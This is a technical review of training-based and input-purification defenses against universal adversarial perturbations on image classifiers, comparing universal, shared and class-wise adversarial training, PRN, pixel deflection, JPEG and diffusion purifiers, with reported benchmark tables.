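If the image-specific attack behind Bunzel's averages comes close to the worst case, the inequality implies that those 30 robust models must have an average accuracy between 46.7% (their accuracy under that attack) and 73.1% (their clean accuracy) under universal perturbations of size 4, the budget they were trained for. At size 10, the inequality gives no lower limit.

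Recent work on universal attacks has done little to fill this gap. Zhang and colleagues published one of the strongest attacks in 2025 and tested it against three methods that clean the input, but not against an adversarially trained network. They used vision transformers, a newer type of network, only without defenses and only to compute perturbations for other networks. Apart from the attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-152 discussed later, there seem to be no published measurements of how well current robust ImageNet models, including transformers, resist adaptive universal perturbations of size 10.

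## How can training target universal perturbations directly?

Standard adversarial training prepares a network for many attacks that a universal attacker can't carry out, and it lowers the network's clean accuracy. Training directly against universal perturbations should lower it less. But computing a strong universal perturbation takes hundreds of gradient steps, too many to repeat for every batch.

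Two papers from late 2018 got around this. Shafahi and colleagues keep a single pattern throughout training and update it once per batch. Mummadi and colleagues compute new patterns for every batch, but each pattern only has to work on a small group of images.

### Universal adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues look for weights w that keep the average loss low under the worst single pattern v:

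minimize over w: [ max over v of (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ + v, yᵢ) ], subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ε

They don't solve the inner maximum anew each time the weights change. Their algorithm alternates between the two sides:

1. Draw a batch of images and add the current v to all of them.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights one step in the direction that lowers the loss.
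3. Using the new weights and the same batch, compute the gradient with respect to v, and update v ← clip( v + ε · sign(gradient) ).
4. Keep v and go on to the next batch.

The step size in the third line equals the whole budget, which is unusually large. Suppose the budget is 8 and the change to one pixel is currently +8. If the next gradient is negative, the change falls to 0, and a second negative gradient takes it to −8. A pattern that starts at zero therefore contains only the values −8, 0 and +8, and it can reverse completely within two batches.

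Each weight update needs two gradient computations, one for the weights and one for the universal perturbation, so training takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

The low-cost version computes the gradients for the weights and the pattern in one pass instead of two. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, works backward from the loss through the layers, producing the gradients for the weights along the way. Continuing to the input gives the gradient for the pixels with little extra computation. The algorithm then updates the weights and the pattern together. The only difference is that the pattern's gradient now comes from the weights before their update. Shafahi and colleagues expected this to matter little, since a universal perturbation depends only weakly on the particular images in a batch.

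On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 and a fresh universal attack on each trained network, they obtained these results:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack | Gradient computations per weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 1 |
| PGD, seven steps | 87.3% | 86.1% | 8 |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% | 2 |
| Low-cost universal | 93.5% | 86.1% | 1 |

Universal training beats PGD training by almost six points under attack because its clean accuracy is six points higher. The attack lowers the universally trained network's accuracy by 1.7 points and the PGD-trained network's by 1.2. The low-compute network matches the universally trained network's clean accuracy but loses 7.4 points under attack, which leaves it level with PGD training at an eighth of the computation.

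### Results on ImageNet

Because the method needs little compute, Shafahi and colleagues could train on all of ImageNet with a budget of 10. They used AlexNet, an early and fairly inaccurate network, and again attacked each trained version separately.

| Training of AlexNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Universal | 49.5% | 42.0% |
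| Low-cost universal | 48.4% | 28.3% |

The defense raised accuracy under attack more than tenfold but lowered accuracy on clean images by seven points. The shortcut reduced accuracy much more here than on CIFAR-10, since the network trained with it lost another 20 points under attack.

Shafahi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-101, a much deeper network. Its accuracy under attack was 7.23% after ordinary training and 74.43% after universal training. They did not report clean accuracy for either version, so the defense's effect on it is unknown.

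The 74.43% is surprisingly high. In the same paper, the larger ResNet-152 scores 76.8% with no defense and no attack. If an ordinary ResNet-101 starts at a similar level, the training and the attack together lower its accuracy by only two or three points, compared with 14.4 points for AlexNet.

There seems to be no published independent test of the ResNet-101 result. The closest is *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, in which Benz and colleagues wrote their own version of universal training because the original code was not public. They trained a wide residual network on ten ImageNet categories with a budget of 8. The undefended network classified 97.6% of clean images correctly, and the defended one classified 81.3% correctly under attack. This loss of 16.3 points, on an easier task and with a smaller budget, is much closer to the AlexNet result than to the ResNet-101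 result. The ResNet-101 figure is best left out of any estimate of what the method achieves until someone reproduces it.

### Shared adversarial training

Mummadi and colleagues modify standard adversarial training so that several images share each perturbation. They split each batch of d images into groups of s and use PGD to compute one perturbation per group. At every PGD step, they average the gradients over the group, use the average to update the group's perturbation, and add the result to all s images. With d = 128 and s = 64, for example, each batch contains two perturbations. With s = 1, the method is standard adversarial training.

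Sharing adds no computing time, because each PGD step still takes one gradient computation for the batch. With four PGD steps, as on CIFAR-10, a weight update takes five gradient computations, compared with two for universal training.

The reason for using groups is a chain of inequalities. Let R(s) be the average loss when every group of s images receives its own worst perturbation. Then:

image-specific risk = R(1) ≥ R(2) ≥ R(4) ≥ … ≥ R(d) ≥ universal risk

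R(s) is at least R(2s) because each large group can be formed by joining two small ones. Applying the large group's worst pattern to both small groups gives the same average loss, and choosing a separate pattern for each may give a higher one. Similarly, the last inequality holds because the worst universal pattern could be applied to every group.

For example, if eight images each fail under a different pattern and under no other, an attacker who can choose a pattern for each image fools all eight. An attacker who must use one pattern for each group of two images fools one image per group, or four in total. With groups of four, the total falls to two, and with a single group of eight, it falls to one.

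Every R(s) is an upper bound on the universal risk, so a network that keeps any one of them low is protected. However, R(1) also counts perturbations that only an image-specific attacker could use, and training against those lowers clean accuracy. A larger group gives a tighter bound and spends less of the training on such perturbations, so the defender can use a larger perturbation budget. With a perturbation budget of 14 in training and a weight of 0.7 on perturbed images, a CIFAR-10 network trained on groups of 64 kept 89.9% clean accuracy, compared with 78.8% for one trained with standard adversarial training.

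A few PGD steps only approximate the worst case, as in standard adversarial training. A group's perturbation is also a poor universal perturbation because it overfits to the images it was computed for, especially when the group is small.

### How much the groups help

Mummadi and colleagues scored these networks by threshold too (the smallest perturbation size found to cause a 75% error rate). They attacked every trained network adaptively. The table sets some of their results beside standard adversarial training at a similar clean accuracy:

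| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, shared (groups of 64) | 93.4% | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10, shared (groups of 64) | 89.9% | 44.1 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 89.7% | 38.1 |
| 200 ImageNet categories, undefended | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| 200 ImageNet categories, shared (groups of 32) | 77.4% | 14.9 |
| 200 ImageNet categories, shared (groups of 32) | 72.7% | 25.6 |
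| 200 ImageNet categories, standard | 71.8% | 23.9 |

Shared training raised the threshold by about half on CIFAR-10 and by more than three quarters on the ImageNet subset without a noticeable loss of clean accuracy. Versions that lowered clean accuracy by three to five points roughly tripled the threshold on both datasets.

The gain over standard adversarial training is smaller, about five or six units on CIFAR-10 at the same clean accuracy. The measured thresholds are noisy and can change by that much between neighboring settings. With equal weight on clean and perturbed images, for instance, shared training gave thresholds of 29.9, 38.1 and 37.6 as the training budget rose from 8 to 10 to 14. The ranking is more reliable than any single comparison, because groups of 64 did better across a wide range of settings and when the researchers switched to the older image-by-image attack.

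Groups of eight did about as well as standard training on CIFAR-10, although the theory gives them a tighter bound. In preliminary experiments, groups larger than 64 brought little further improvement.

On the ImageNet subset, the two methods perform almost equally well when the defender gives up only two or three points of clean accuracy. Standard training reached a threshold of 20.2 at 74.8% clean accuracy, and shared training reached 19.7 at 75.2%. With stronger training, both methods reached a threshold of 28.9, but clean accuracy was 66.7% with standard training and 70.0% with shared training.

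A higher threshold has little practical value once perturbations are so large that people can't recognize the image either. A perturbation of size 50 is no longer subtle, and in one of Mummadi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 examples, the larger patterns make a cat unrecognizable to a person.

### Can one pattern keep up with the weights?

In universal adversarial training, the network's weights change with every batch, but the perturbation receives only one update per batch. Mummadi and colleagues considered it unclear whether the perturbation could keep up. If it fell behind, the network would be training against an outdated attack, much like a network trained on a stored set of perturbations.

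Attacking the finished network with newly computed patterns is a good test of whether the training pattern kept up with the network. If the network had trained on outdated patterns, new ones should work well, as they did in the stored-set experiments. On CIFAR-10, new patterns lowered the universally trained network's accuracy by only 1.7 points, so its training pattern must have kept up reasonably well. The older image-by-image algorithm produced an even weaker attack, which left accuracy at 93.3%.

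The large step size probably explains this, because it lets the pattern change quickly enough to reverse within two batches. Shafahi and colleagues also tried updating the pattern with small steps along the plain gradient, and there the doubt proved justified. Accuracy on each batch was visibly no different after the update, whereas the sign update clearly lowered it at each step. The small updates were hardly strengthening the attack, and the resulting networks were relatively vulnerable to universal perturbations.

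Other results suggest the margin is thin. The version that uses less compute calculates the pattern's gradient just one weight update earlier, yet its accuracy under attack was 5.7 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 13.7 points lower on AlexNet. The AlexNet trained with the full algorithm also lost 7.5 points to a fresh attack, far more than the CIFAR-10 network. Keeping up may be harder on ImageNet, with its 1,000 categories and more varied images, or AlexNet may be too small to learn the defense well.

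No published experiment compares universal and shared training directly. Mummadi and colleagues tested their method against stored-set training and fictitious play, and Shafahi and colleagues tested theirs against image-specific training. One team reports thresholds and the other reports accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget, so their results can't be used to rank the two methods.

### One pattern per category

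To find a weakness in universal perturbations, Benz and colleagues computed one for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured its effect on each category separately. Accuracy fell in every category except "bird". Universal perturbations tend to contain features of one category, so this one probably made most images look like birds to the network, which would not reduce its accuracy on actual birds. On CIFAR-100, the network remained highly accurate on many categories under attack.

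Training against a single pattern therefore prepares a network better for attacks on some classes than on others. After universal adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was still comparatively low for birds, cats, deer and dogs.

Their solution, class-wise universal training, keeps one pattern for each category. During training, every image receives the pattern for its correct label. One backward pass supplies the gradients for the weights and all the patterns, as in the low-cost algorithm, so the extra patterns take up memory but add almost no training time. Choosing the right pattern requires knowing what each image shows, so an attacker can't use the patterns, but the defender can because the training images are labeled.

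The class-wise patterns are a stronger attack than a single universal pattern. On an ordinary ResNet-18, they cut accuracy to about 10% or less in every CIFAR-10 category, while a single universal pattern left overall accuracy at 20.9%. The reasoning is the same as for the chain of group risks, with categories as the groups. An attacker who can choose a pattern for each category could choose the same one for all, so the class-wise risk is at least as high as the universal risk, and a network that resists the worst class-wise patterns also resists the worst universal one.

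These are the results for wide residual networks with a budget of 8. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under universal attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Ten ImageNet categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% / 20.2% | 81.9% / 5.4% | 97.6% / 49.6% |
| PGD, seven steps | 86.8% / 86.1% | 60.5% / 59.8% | not reported |
| Universal | 94.4% / 89.8% | 76.0% / 71.8% | 89.0% / 81.3% |
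| Class-wise universal | 94.9% / 94.8% | 77.1% / 74.0% | 91.0% / 90.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and the ten ImageNet categories, the attack lowers the class-wise network's accuracy by less than one point. The reason to target universal perturbations is clearest on CIFAR-100, where PGD training reduces clean accuracy by 21 points and class-wise training by five.

Benz and colleagues' PGD result on CIFAR-10 matches that of Shafahi and colleagues, at 86.1% accuracy under attack, but their universal training result is two points lower. Benz and colleagues describe universal training as a concurrent update with no extra computation, so they may have reimplemented the version that needs less computation. If so, their network did better than the original, which scored 86.1%.

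There are two reasons for caution about the class-wise results. First, the attack may have been fairly weak, since it left an undefended wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with 20.2% accuracy, while Shafahi and colleagues reduced a similar network to 9.2%. A stronger attack might find perturbations that this one missed. Second, the method has not been shown to work with many categories. A batch of 128 images contains about 13 per category on CIFAR-10 and about one on CIFAR-100, and the gain over universal training was five points on CIFAR-10 but only two on CIFAR-100. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, most patterns would receive no update from a batch that size.

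A mathematical guarantee would rule out stronger attacks, but current methods can't provide a useful one for these networks. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) reports guaranteed accuracies of just 0.87% for universal training and 1.51% for class-wise training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. Such guarantees are often far too pessimistic. The same method guarantees 0.0% for a PGD-trained network, although similar networks keep about 86% accuracy under the universal attacks researchers have tried. The low figures don't show that the defenses can be broken, but without a useful guarantee, the only evidence for the defenses is how well they withstand attacks.

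### Later variants

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Universal Attack via Curvature-Aware Category Adversarial Training*, extended the idea of using one pattern per category. They argue that a pattern meant for all images contains much that is irrelevant to any one category, and that training on this excess curves the decision boundary in a way that leads to more errors. They build each category's pattern by accumulating gradients over many steps.

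To save time, they also compute the patterns for the next epoch in parallel, while the network trains on the current ones. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that the method achieves better accuracy under universal attack than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with fewer training resources. Because the patterns are prepared an epoch ahead, they lag behind the weights by many updates, so the method depends on them remaining effective for that long.

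The main recent successor doesn't compute universal perturbations at all. Sun and colleagues designed their 2025 method, Democratic Training, for someone who has received a finished network and has only a few clean images to repair it with. It relies on a side effect of universal perturbations inside the network. They convert the outputs of a layer's neurons into proportions p(k) that add up to one, and compute the entropy:

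H = −Σ p(k) · log p(k)

The entropy is high when many neurons contribute about equally and low when a few dominate. In a late layer of a ResNet-50, it was 7.1 for clean images and about 5.6 for images carrying a targeted universal perturbation. Sun and colleagues concluded that the perturbation supplies a few features that dominate those of the image.

Democratic Training reproduces this effect one image at a time by changing a clean image's pixels, within the budget, to lower the entropy of a late layer. It then trains the network to classify both the changed image and the original correctly. The defender doesn't need to know which label an attacker will target. The repair took 19 minutes per network on average.

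The repair raised average accuracy over seven networks from 12.6% to 69.3% against perturbations computed on the original networks, and lowered accuracy on clean images by about two points. When Sun and colleagues computed new perturbations on six of the repaired networks, accuracy averaged 48.6%, compared with 66.5% for the same six under the old perturbations. The share of images that received the attacker's label rose from under 3% to 23.6%, compared with about 81% before the repair.

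Much of the protection remains after the attacker recomputes the pattern, but the drop is far larger than the 1.7 points for universal training on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because Democratic Training had much less data and time, and most of the networks it was tested on used harder datasets. Sun and colleagues compared it with brief PGD fine-tuning and TRADES, but not with universal, shared or class-wise training. There is no evidence yet that Democratic Training is the better choice for a defender with enough data and time for full training.

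### The cost in image-specific robustness

Training aimed at universal perturbations gives much less protection against image-specific ones. The chain of risks allows for this, because it puts no upper limit on the image-specific risk of a network whose universal risk is low. Shafahi and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10, using 20 PGD steps and a budget of 8 for the image-specific attack:

| Training | Accuracy under universal attack | Accuracy under image-specific attack |
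|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Single-step (FGSM) | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, seven steps | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal, sign update | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Universal, Adam update | 91.6% | 2.6% |

The last two networks differ only in how the training updated the pattern. Adam is a common optimizer that adjusts the size of each step to the recent gradients. The two networks are equally robust to universal perturbations, yet one keeps 17.2% accuracy under image-specific attack and the other keeps almost none. Robustness to universal perturbations therefore does not reliably indicate robustness in general.

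Shafahi and colleagues present the 17.2% as an added benefit, since single-step training takes about as much computation and scores 0.0%. But that baseline probably failed because of "catastrophic overfitting", which *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes as a network's sudden loss of all robustness to PGD during single-step training. The same paper finds that single-step training can work if the defender chooses suitable settings or stops before the collapse, and a baseline trained that way would have made 17.2% look less impressive.

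The weakness matters most if the attacker can see the weights. Shafahi and colleagues also computed image-specific perturbations on other networks and transferred them to the universally trained one. The universally trained network kept 90% to 91% accuracy when the perturbations came from ordinary or single-step networks, and 70.4% when they came from a PGD-trained network. Perturbations computed on the universally trained network transferred unusually well to other networks. They cut the accuracy of an ordinary network to 22.0%, while those from a PGD-trained network left it at 77.4%. An attacker could exploit this by training a universally robust network and computing perturbations on it.

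Mummadi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their experiment on Cityscapes, a set of street-scene photographs. They tuned shared and standard training to give about the same performance on clean images, slightly below that of the undefended network. This allowed a budget of 30 for shared training, with groups of five images, and a budget of 8 for standard training. They then looked for the smallest perturbation that made the network output the labels of a different street scene for 95% of the pixels.

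| Training | Smallest universal perturbation found | Smallest image-specific perturbation found |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 19.9 | about 3 |
| Standard | 62.5 | 11 |
| Shared | 111.7 | 5.9 |

Compared with standard training, shared training nearly doubled the size of the universal perturbation needed to fool the network but nearly halved the size of the image-specific one. The network was still about twice as robust to image-specific perturbations as it was with no defense. Universal perturbations that aimed only to cause errors needed a size of 8.5 against the undefended network, 25 after standard training and 47.8 after shared training. All of these sizes are upper limits, and the researchers tested the universal perturbations on only 16 images.

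The researchers attribute the trade-off to the limit described earlier, that a universal perturbation can add structure to an unknown image but can't erase what is already there. A perturbation shared by a group of images falls between universal and image-specific ones. It could erase details from one or two images, but a single pattern can't cancel the different edges of 64 images, even though all of them are known. As the groups grow, the training perturbations increasingly consist of added structure. The network learns to ignore this structure but gets little training in recognizing objects whose own features have been weakened.

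This would explain both columns of the Cityscapes table. It also fits the CIFAR-10 results, since universal training never exposes the network to a perturbation that erases details of a particular image. Mummadi and colleagues offer it as a possible explanation and illustrate it with one street scene. They did not measure how much of a typical perturbation adds structure and how much removes it.

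## Can a network in front of the classifier remove the perturbation?

Unlike the defenses so far, which all change the classifier's weights, input cleaning processes each image before the classifier receives it. A cleaner might learn to recognize a universal perturbation, because the attacker adds the same pattern to every image, but the attacker has many patterns to choose from. The defender also can't know in advance which images are perturbed, so the cleaner has to do little harm to clean ones.

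### The perturbation rectifying network

Akhtar and colleagues designed the PRN as a small network that takes an image and outputs another of the same size. It consists of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across their input and produce one map per filter. The first layer turns the image into 64 maps. Five residual blocks of two layers each then process these maps, and two final layers reduce them to 16 maps and then to the three color channels.

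For training, Akhtar and colleagues connected the PRN to the classifier, froze the classifier's weights and adjusted only those of the PRN:

minimize over the weights of R: (1/N) Σ L( f(R(xᵢ′)), f(xᵢ) )

Here R is the PRN, f is the frozen classifier and xᵢ′ is a training image with or without a perturbation. The loss L compares f(R(xᵢ′)), the classifier's prediction for the PRN's output, with f(xᵢ), the label that the classifier gives to the clean image, which may be wrong. If the classifier labels a clean photograph of a husky as a wolf, the PRN learns to make it predict "wolf" for the perturbed photograph too. Even a perfect PRN would therefore only restore the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

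The loss compares the labels that the classifier gives to the PRN's output and the clean image, not their pixels, so the two images may differ. This makes the task easier, but it means the PRN is trained for one particular classifier.

The PRN probably recognizes perturbations by their local texture, which would help explain why it can remove patterns that were not in its training set. Its layers apply the same filters everywhere, so it can't easily memorize a pattern and subtract it position by position. If the residual blocks use 3×3 filters like the other layers, each output pixel depends on only a 27×27 window of input pixels, and the whole network has about 380,000 weights.

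### Making 250 training perturbations from 20

The experiments with stored sets showed that a network easily overfits to a few perturbations, so a PRN needs many for training. But the original algorithm took Akhtar and colleagues several hours to compute a single perturbation for a network such as GoogLeNet.

They computed 25 perturbations per classifier with an ℓ∞ norm of 10 and 25 with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000. Each changed at least 80% of labels. The normalized inner product between any two of the same type was at most 0.15, so the patterns were clearly different. They used 20 of each type for training and the other five for testing.

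A random walk then produced 230 more training patterns of each type. For the ℓ2 type, it works as follows:

1. Start with a pattern of zeros.
2. Pick one of the 20 real perturbations at random and add it at a random strength, between zero and the unused part of the budget.
3. Repeat until the norm is practically 2,000.

Suppose the first step adds a pattern with a norm of 1,200. The second step can then add up to 800. Suppose it adds a different pattern with a norm of 400. Because the two patterns are nearly perpendicular, their sum has a norm of about √(1,200² + 400²), or 1,265, which leaves up to 735 for the third step.

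For the ℓ∞ type, the walk stops when the largest pixel change reaches 10. The result enters the training set only if its ℓ2 norm is at least the average norm of the 20 real perturbations. This second condition filters out patterns where one extreme pixel ended the walk while the rest was still too faint to fool the classifier.

These mixtures should work because of the geometry that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described. Many images share the directions that lead most quickly to a decision boundary. The boundary curves along some of these directions in a way that lets one small step take many images across it. The 20 real perturbations point in such directions, so a mixture of them with positive weights should too.

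The mixtures usually changed fewer labels than the real perturbations, but Akhtar and colleagues considered their fooling ratios acceptable. Adding the mixtures to the training set made the PRN learn faster and perform better. Generating all 230 took about one minute for the ℓ2 type and nearly ten for the ℓ∞ type.

However, mixing adds no new directions to the training set, because every mixture lies in the space spanned by the same 20 patterns. The five test patterns were a fair check on this limit, since each was nearly perpendicular to every training pattern.

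Akhtar and colleagues took five crops from each of 40,000 ImageNet photographs, which gave 200,000 training images, and added one of the 250 perturbations to about half of them. They trained a separate PRN for each classifier and each type of perturbation.

### Restoration, and what the 97.5% measures

The test used 10,000 new images, each with a 50% chance of carrying one of the five held-out patterns. The attack was static because the perturbations came from the undefended classifiers. The table gives restoration accuracy for the PRN alone. "Selected" images are those that the undefended classifier labels correctly when clean.

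| Classifier | ℓ2, all images | ℓ2, selected | ℓ∞, all images | ℓ∞, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 97.0% | 92.4% | 95.6% | 91.3% |
| CaffeNet | 95.1% | 89.9% | 93.6% | 88.7% |
| VGG-F | 93.2% | 86.2% | 90.3% | 83.2% |

The paper's headline success rate of "up to 97.5%" is a different measurement, taken on the full system, in which a separate detector flags images that look perturbed. The classifier receives the PRN's output for flagged images and the original image for all others. This avoids some of the 1% to 2% loss in accuracy that the PRN sometimes caused on clean images.

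Akhtar and colleagues scored the full system with the formula used for restoration accuracy and called the result the "defense rate". The best value in their main results, 97.5%, comes from GoogLeNet, with training on ℓ∞ perturbations and testing on ℓ2 ones. On the selected images, the same system scored 94.9%.

The 97.5% figure is relative to GoogLeNet's accuracy on clean images, which is 69.3%, so the defended network labels about 67.6% of the test set correctly. Half of the test images were never perturbed, so the figure is not the share of attacks that the defense stopped.

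A test in the paper's supplement is easier to interpret. Akhtar and colleagues added ℓ2 perturbations to all 10,000 images, and GoogLeNet with the PRN classified 65.97% of them correctly. Their reported gain implies that accuracy without the PRN was about 15%. Against this static attack, the PRN restored accuracy to within 3.3 points of the clean accuracy.

### Other classifiers and larger perturbations

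Borkar and colleagues extended the static tests to two deeper classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and to several other cleaners. The table below uses their restoration scores to show how much of the gap between each classifier's floor and 1 the cleaner closed, so zero means no benefit. The perturbations have an ℓ∞ norm of 10.

| Cleaner | CaffeNet | VGG-F | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
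| PRN | 84% | 74% | 86% | 3% | 50% |
| Pixel deflection | 69% | 50% | 62% | 43% | 53% |
| Feature distillation | 19% | 16% | 52% | 11% | 2% |
| JPEG | −10% | 19% | 45% | 4% | 0% |
| High-level guided denoiser | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 21% |

The PRN did best on the three classifiers that its designers had used, and it achieved almost nothing on VGG-16.

This failure may have less to do with VGG-16 than it seems. In another comparison in the same paper, Borkar and colleagues used publicly available versions of the competing defenses. If they did the same here, the PRN may have been trained with another classifier. Akhtar and colleagues had found that a PRN works less well on a classifier it was not built for, with restoration as low as 69.3% in one pairing. The PRN also did better on VGG-16 against ℓ2 perturbations, scoring 0.834 compared with a floor of 0.697.

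The effect of larger perturbations is clearer. Borkar and colleagues kept defenses built for a budget of 10 and raised the size of the attack on CaffeNet:

| Perturbation size | No defense | PRN | Pixel deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.596 | 0.936 | 0.873 |
| 15 | 0.543 | 0.603 | 0.616 |
| 20 | 0.525 | 0.555 | 0.549 |
| 25 | 0.519 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

Increasing the perturbation size from 10 to 15 removed most of the PRN's benefit. If the PRN does no harm to clean images, these scores correspond to an accuracy of about 49% at size 10 and about 12% at size 15. CaffeNet's accuracy with no defense is 10.9% at size 10, so a perturbation of size 15 does about as much damage with the PRN as one of size 10 does without it.

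The PRN probably responds incorrectly to the stronger texture because it is unlike anything in its training set. The result also suggests that the PRN doesn't simply subtract as much of the pattern as it was built to handle, since that would reduce a perturbation of size 15 to size 5, which should do much less damage than one of size 10. Training on a range of sizes might help, but neither team reports trying it.

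A perturbation of size 15 exceeds the test's limit of 10, but a real attacker has no reason to keep to that limit. Borkar and colleagues note that the perturbations become visible at 25, so people could still miss some attacks stronger than 10.

### Compression

Compression is the simplest way to clean an image because it needs no training. JPEG uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness to fine ripples. JPEG then stores the weaker and finer waves less precisely or drops them. This may remove a faint perturbation, but it may also remove details that the classifier needs.

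Akhtar and colleagues tested this idea on GoogLeNet by deleting every wave whose strength fell below a threshold. The best threshold gave 47.91% accuracy on the same 10,000 perturbed images on which the PRN reached 65.97%. That is far better than no cleaning but 21 points below accuracy on unperturbed images, and higher thresholds increasingly blurred the images.

The comparison even favored the DCT, since every image was perturbed and 47.91% was the best result from several thresholds. In practice, a defender doesn't know which images are perturbed, so a threshold strong enough to clean those would also blur the clean ones.

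In the tests by Borkar and colleagues, JPEG compression helped noticeably only on GoogLeNet and slightly on VGG-F. It made no difference on ResNet-152, the strongest classifier in the comparison. Feature distillation, which adapts compression to neural networks, did somewhat better on most classifiers but closed more than a fifth of the gap only on GoogLeNet.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers a reason for such weak results. It compares how several cleaners change a clean image, and finds that JPEG and simple blurring filters barely change it. A cleaner that changes so little can also let much of a perturbation through.

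### Pixel deflection and the guided denoiser

Prakash and colleagues developed pixel deflection against image-specific attacks. It replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, which breaks up the precise arrangement of the perturbation. A wavelet filter then smooths away the resulting specks by separating the image into coarse and fine detail and weakening the fine detail.

Pixel deflection was not designed for universal perturbations, but it was the most consistent cleaning method in the comparison by Borkar and colleagues. It covered between 43% and 69% of the distance on all five classifiers, and it beat the PRN on both VGG-16 and ResNet-152. A method that isn't fitted to one classifier's perturbations is less affected when the classifier changes. However, a larger budget defeated pixel deflection just as quickly as it defeated the PRN.

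The high-level guided denoiser, by Liao and colleagues, is closer in design to the PRN. It is also a network in front of the classifier, but it learns to produce images that cause nearly the same activity in the classifier's late layers as the clean images do, instead of being trained on the final labels. The idea is that a small leftover error in the pixels can grow from layer to layer, so the error should be measured in the late layers.

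Borkar and colleagues could test the denoiser only on ResNet-152, because its developers had not released a trained version for any other classifier in the comparison. The denoiser's restoration accuracy was 0.739, against a floor of 0.670. It did much better against some other kinds of universal perturbation and much worse against others, so this one score is weak evidence about the design as a whole.

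### A purifier trained without labels

The PRN and the guided denoiser each depend on a particular classifier. In *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Naseer, Khan and colleagues tried to build a cleaner that would work in front of any vision system. Their "neural representation purifier" is trained against perturbations that change as it learns, much as in adversarial training, but only the cleaner is trained.

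The training needs neither labels nor the classifier that the purifier will later protect. It uses a fixed VGG network to measure how an image looks to a neural network. Each round has two parts:

1. Add random noise to a clean image, then take repeated gradient steps within the budget to push its features in the VGG network as far as possible from those of the clean image.
2. Train the purifier to turn the result back into an image whose features are close to the clean ones.

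The purifier's loss also includes the difference in pixels and the output of a second network, a critic that learns to tell purified images from clean ones. The critic's output trains the purifier to restore fine texture instead of producing a blur. The feature term matters most, however, because training failed to produce a useful result when Naseer and colleagues removed it from the loss.

They also left out a direct connection from the purifier's input to its output, which could have carried the perturbation straight through. Such connections are common in image restoration because they preserve detail.

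25,000 photographs were enough to train the purifier. It did far better than earlier cleaners against image-specific perturbations of size 16 computed on a group of other networks. The strongest of these attacks succeeded on 31.9% of images with the purifier and on 74.5% to 84.9% with seven other cleaners. With the guided denoiser, the simplest attack succeeded on only 4.9% of images, but the strongest succeeded on 82.6%.

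Naseer and colleagues also tested perturbations from a generator network, which produces a new pattern for each image. One version cut the classifier's accuracy to 23.7%, and the purifier raised it to 94.1%. JPEG compression instead lowered it from 23.7% to 18.0%. On clean images, the purifier lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 95.6%.

None of these attacks adds one fixed pattern to every image, so they don't test how well the purifier removes universal perturbations. They were also fairly easy to defend against, because the attacker computed them on other networks and the classifier had already been adversarially trained. In later tests without those two advantages, the purifier did much worse.

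### Diffusion purification

The newest cleaners use diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. Such a model learns to remove random noise from images in many small steps. To clean an image, the defender first adds noise on purpose:

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

The number a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. If the noise was strong enough to mask the perturbation, little of the pattern remains for the model to restore, and it fills in the missing detail using what it has learned about natural images.

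The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls it the canonical diffusion-based defense for images. DiffPure doesn't require retraining the classifier or any examples of perturbations.

Choosing the amount of noise is difficult. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) argues that adding equal noise to all pixels is a basic flaw, because it damages normal pixels along with the perturbation and causes misclassification, while weak noise doesn't defend well enough. The paper proposes varying the noise across the image instead. The problem should be worse for universal perturbations on ImageNet, because they are usually larger than image-specific ones, so masking them takes more noise and destroys more of the image.

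*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that diffusion also changes clean images much more than JPEG does, and that purifiers in general rarely restore a perturbed image to the original. They mostly smooth the perturbation, so that it pushes the image more weakly and in a more uniform direction.

Speed is another drawback. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the many denoising steps as too slow for real-time defense. The defense therefore can't be used in some of the situations where universal perturbations are most worrying, such as a sticker on the camera of a moving car.

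### Tests on universal perturbations in 2025 and 2026

Sun and colleagues compared their own defense with DensePure, a 2023 method that cleans images with a diffusion model. DensePure cleans each image several times with different random noise, has the classifier label every version and takes the most common label. Under targeted universal perturbations, accuracy averaged 80.2% over six networks, and only 1.0% of images received the attacker's label. But accuracy on unperturbed images fell by 12.1 points, and every image took longer to classify.

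The 80.2% has the same problem as the TRADES result from that paper. A loss of 12.1 points would leave a clean accuracy of at most 72.7%, so the 80.2% and the 12.1-point loss probably come from different networks or test images. The low success rate for the attacker's label is still good evidence that DensePure disrupts these perturbations, at least when they are static, as they most likely were.

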